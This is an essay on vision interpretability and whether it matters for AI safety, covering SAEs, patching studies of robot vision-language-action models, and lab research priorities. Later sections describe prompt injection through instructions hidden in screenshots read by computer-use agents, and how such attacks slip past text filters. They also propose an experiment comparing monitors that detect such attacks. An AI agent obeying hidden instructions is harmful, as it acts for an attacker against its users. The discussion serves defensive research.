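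Vision researchers have mostly found ways to name the model components and features they study. TextSpan labels CLIP's heads with captions, class circuits start from ImageNet's class names, and language models label SAE features. The block that represents curve orientation as a loop is only a partial exception, because people already had a word for curves.

Joseph argued that language may be a special case among modalities, much as ordinary algebra is a special case of abstract algebra, although interpretability researchers often treat other modalities as extensions of language. Text is unusually easy to interpret because people have already divided the world into convenient units before they write about it. A future system might learn from sensors for ultraviolet light or magnetic fields and divide the world in ways that no human language does. Joseph saw an early version of this problem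 in DINO, which learns without text. This may free the model from some human biases but may also make it harder to understand.

Joseph described these ideas as intuitions that still needed formal treatment. The survey of 6,600 features gives them little support so far, since DINOv2 had roughly the same mix of features as CLIP. However, people who sort features into familiar categories are likely to miss unfamiliar ones. A fairer comparison would test whether DINOv2 has more features that labellers couldn't explain than CLIP does, and whether it relies on them more.

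Safety researchers want to know about things in the world, such as whether a system is about to harm someone, while most interpretability results describe the inside of the network. Images may make the link between the two easier to study, because a researcher can move an object or a lamp and see which features change in response. However, current methods treat the statistics of words and the statistics of objects in much the same way, so it isn't clear that images offer an advantage yet.

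Vision interpretability would matter more to alignment if its lessons helped with language models. The best example is still the original Circuits work on InceptionV1, and since 2023 methods have mostly moved from language models to vision. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph hoped that researchers would try TextSpan on language models. Block-sparse featurizers are another candidate, because language models could also represent some concepts in several dimensions. The studies discussed here don't show that either method has solved a known problem in language models.

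### Image methods against simpler ones

The critic's test can now be applied to several image tasks with a real competitor.

| Task | Mechanistic method | Competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore misleading cues in ImageNet photographs | Disable features found in circuits: 0.904 | SpuFix: 0.917 | Slightly worse, but needs one image per class |
| Remove one style from Stable Diffusion and keep the others | SAeUron: 98.7% of other styles kept | SalUn: 90.4% | Better on styles, worse on objects |
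| Get the requested colour from FLUX.1[schnell] | Features chosen from a graph: 82.1% | Features often active together with red: 76.7% | No statistically significant difference |

The SAE defence against typographic attacks roughly tied with a method designed for that purpose. SAeUron's result on styles is the only clear win for SAEs, and its SAE was trained on the same styles that the benchmark tests.

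Closed-form editing has a stronger practical record, since Unified Concept Editing erased objects better than fine-tuning did. But it isn't clear that this success came from mechanistic interpretability. The method edits every cross-attention layer, and a description of the architecture shows that the caption enters there, without any causal tracing. Someone who accepts the critic's distinction could count this as a success only for interpretability in the broad sense.

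These tasks also differ from alignment research because in each of them the researcher already knows what to remove, such as a painter's style or a misleading patch of graffiti. An alignment researcher may need to find a bad behaviour that nobody has described, in a model that could be hiding it. The closest vision result is probably Gandelsman and colleagues' use of neuron descriptions to predict new pictures that CLIP would misclassify. To meet the critic's standard, the method would also have to beat a search that ignores the neurons, such as generating many odd pictures and keeping those that CLIP gets wrong.

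### Robots that follow the picture

Joseph's argument from multimodality is strongest for systems that act on what they see. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. In October 2026, Theodor Wulff and Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester applied patching to two of these models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*

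Both models pass the images and the instruction through a vision-language model, then generate the movements with a separate transformer called the action expert. It works somewhat like a diffusion model. Training mixes random noise $x_0$ with a demonstrated sequence of movements $x_1$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference between the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \mathcal{M} = \lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o) - (x_1-x_0)\rVert^2 .$$

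Here $o$ is the information the vision-language model provides about the scene and the instruction, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the error. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from demonstrations of ten tasks, changed only the instruction, and measured how much $\mathcal{M}$ changed when they restored the original activation at one layer of the action expert.

| Change to the instruction | Effect on the action expert |
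|---|---|
| Synonym for an object or action | Fairly weak |
| More general word, such as "fruit" for "apple" | Fairly weak |
| Opposite direction, such as "right" for "left" | Strongest in the early layers of both models |
| Object that isn't in the scene | In GR00T, about the same as a synonym |
| No instruction at all | Strong, especially in GR00T's late layers |

The result for absent objects is the most worrying. A robot told to pick up something that isn't there should probably stop or ask. A small change in the error suggests that the model instead keeps predicting much the same movements as before.

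However, Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the prediction error against the movements demonstrated for the original instruction. If "left" becomes "right" and the robot correctly plans to go right, the error still rises, as it would for a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that the words affect the predicted movements, but not that the model understands the words. They also used recorded data and never let the robots carry out the changed instructions.

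Wulff and Cangelosi relate their findings to a March 2026 study of five such models by Grant, Zhao and Wang, who reported that fine-tuned models rely almost entirely on vision. When Grant and colleagues gave a model no instruction but inserted the visual activations from a normal run, it behaved almost as usual. One reason may be that if a certain arrangement of objects always came with the same instruction in training, a model could infer the task from the scene alone.

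This supports Joseph's claim that researchers can't understand such a system from its language alone. Someone who examined only how the model processes the instruction could find a detailed representation of it and still be wrong about what controls the robot. But it doesn't refute the critic, because researchers can find the same problem with a much simpler test, deleting the instruction and seeing whether the robot does the task anyway. Patching also shows which layers are involved, but nobody has yet used that information to make a robot follow instructions better than ordinary training on more varied scenes would.

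The study also suggests that these tools may not work reliably when transferred to a new kind of model. Attribution patching correlated strongly with activation patching in GR00T (0.95) but not significantly in π0.5 (0.09), where the gradient estimate often had the wrong sign for changes of direction. Excluding those changes hardly improved the correlation. Grant and colleagues found that averaging activations over tokens destroyed information the robot needed, even when reconstruction looked good. Several vision-transformer circuit methods similarly average over patches.

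### Whether tools for text would be enough

Multimodal chatbots usually connect an image encoder to a language model through a small adapter. If the language model represents images with the same features it uses for text, existing interpretability tools built for text could cover much of the system. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence for these shared features. It reports that the encoder's output matches the language model's features best in the middle and late layers, even though the adapter feeds into the first layer.

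*LatentLens* (2026) is less optimistic. It reviews earlier work using the logit lens, comparisons with word embeddings, SAEs and probes, and describes results from the embedding-based and trained methods as inconclusive on whether the image tokens in a language model are interpretable. It proposes a new method for reading them. Even a perfect reading of the language model would miss anything the image encoder had already discarded or distorted, a limit that also applied to the circuit graph of Gemma miscounting fingers.

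Researchers at Anthropic have studied visual concepts without an image encoder. In an October 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, they examined faces drawn in text, either with keyboard characters or in SVG, a code for describing shapes. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the code for a circle activated "eye" features only when the circle was part of a larger drawing that activated "face" features. Strengthening certain features turned a frown into a smile or added wrinkles. So a language model can represent the parts of a picture in context, and interpretability tools built for text can find and change those representations. We can't infer from this how the model would process a photograph of the same face.

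Agents that operate a computer from screenshots pose a more practical problem. An attacker can put an instruction in a picture on a web page, where a filter that reads only the page's text will miss it. Typographic attacks on CLIP show that image encoders can give too much weight to written words in a picture. No patching study of screen-reading agents seems comparable to the one on robots, so it's unclear whether mechanistic methods would help. A simple defence is to extract the text from each screenshot and filter that as well. Interpretability would be more useful if the attacker used a pattern of pixels that influences the model but contains no readable text.

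### The laboratories' priorities

Leading laboratories have meanwhile been reconsidering how to use interpretability on language models. The podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a change from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely to treating interpretability as one useful tool among many. Nanda used to see a "low chance of incredibly big deal" and now sees a "high chance of medium big deal".

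According to the summary, SAEs, once the field's main hope, have also fallen short of expectations, and simple probes have outperformed more elaborate techniques. Nanda's team has given SAEs a lower priority as a result. This matters for vision because much of the recent work there depends on them. Prisma's developers released dozens of image SAEs in 2025, around the time one of the best-known groups studying the method was losing confidence in it.

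Nanda calls the new approach pragmatic. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he argues that researchers need objective tasks because they can very easily fool themselves about what a model is doing. These tasks should also be proxies for problems that will matter later, such as preventing evaluation awareness in future models. He still leaves room for research driven by curiosity rather than application.

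By this standard, few of the image studies would count as progress on safety, since erasing Van Gogh's style is a poor stand-in for detecting deception. But image research could still meet the standard. For example, a test of whether an agent has obeyed an instruction hidden in a screenshot would be objective and would resemble a problem that companies deploying agents already have.

Other people are more willing to wait for practical results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that deep causal theories have always led to new techniques and products in science and engineering. It also urges researchers to work on problems that matter instead of toy problems, so its practical advice is close to Nanda's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that many of the risks of generative AI come from not knowing how it works. His argument is general, but an image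 encoder that nobody understands would add to the problem.

Meta may be an exception to the focus on language. Joseph now leads the company's interpretability community and works there on video world models, which learn to predict what happens in a scene. A laboratory that expects its most capable systems to learn from video has a more direct reason to study vision than one whose main product is a language model.

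### Results that would change each side's mind

A single experiment could address both Joseph's original claim and the critic's reply. Researchers would take an agent that reads screenshots, hide instructions in some of the images, and record when the agent obeys. They would then compare several monitors at the same rate of false alarms:

1. A filter that reads the agent's written reasoning and actions.
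2. A text filter applied to words extracted from the screenshot.
3. A linear probe on the language model's activations.
4. A probe on the image encoder's activations.
5. A monitor built from the encoder's sparse features or circuits.

If the first three monitors caught nearly all the attacks, Joseph would have less reason to call vision interpretability necessary for safety. If only the last two worked, text-only tools would have a gap that matters in practice. The results should change the critic's mind only if the fifth monitor beat the fourth, which is a probe, because a probe needs no account of the mechanism. The test would have to include kinds of attack that were not used to build the monitors, since a probe trained on labelled examples is hard to beat on similar ones.

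The commenter who favoured image models for their convenience needs different evidence. A convincing success would be for researchers to explain Stable Diffusion's autoencoder in enough detail to build a working copy by hand, as was done for InceptionV1's curve neurons, and then get a language-model result that depended on something they had learned. If they made a serious attempt at such a small model, with the right output known for every input, and still couldn't explain most of it, that would count against both the commenter's hope and the more ambitious goals of language-model interpretability, since language models are larger and lack a known right output for every input.
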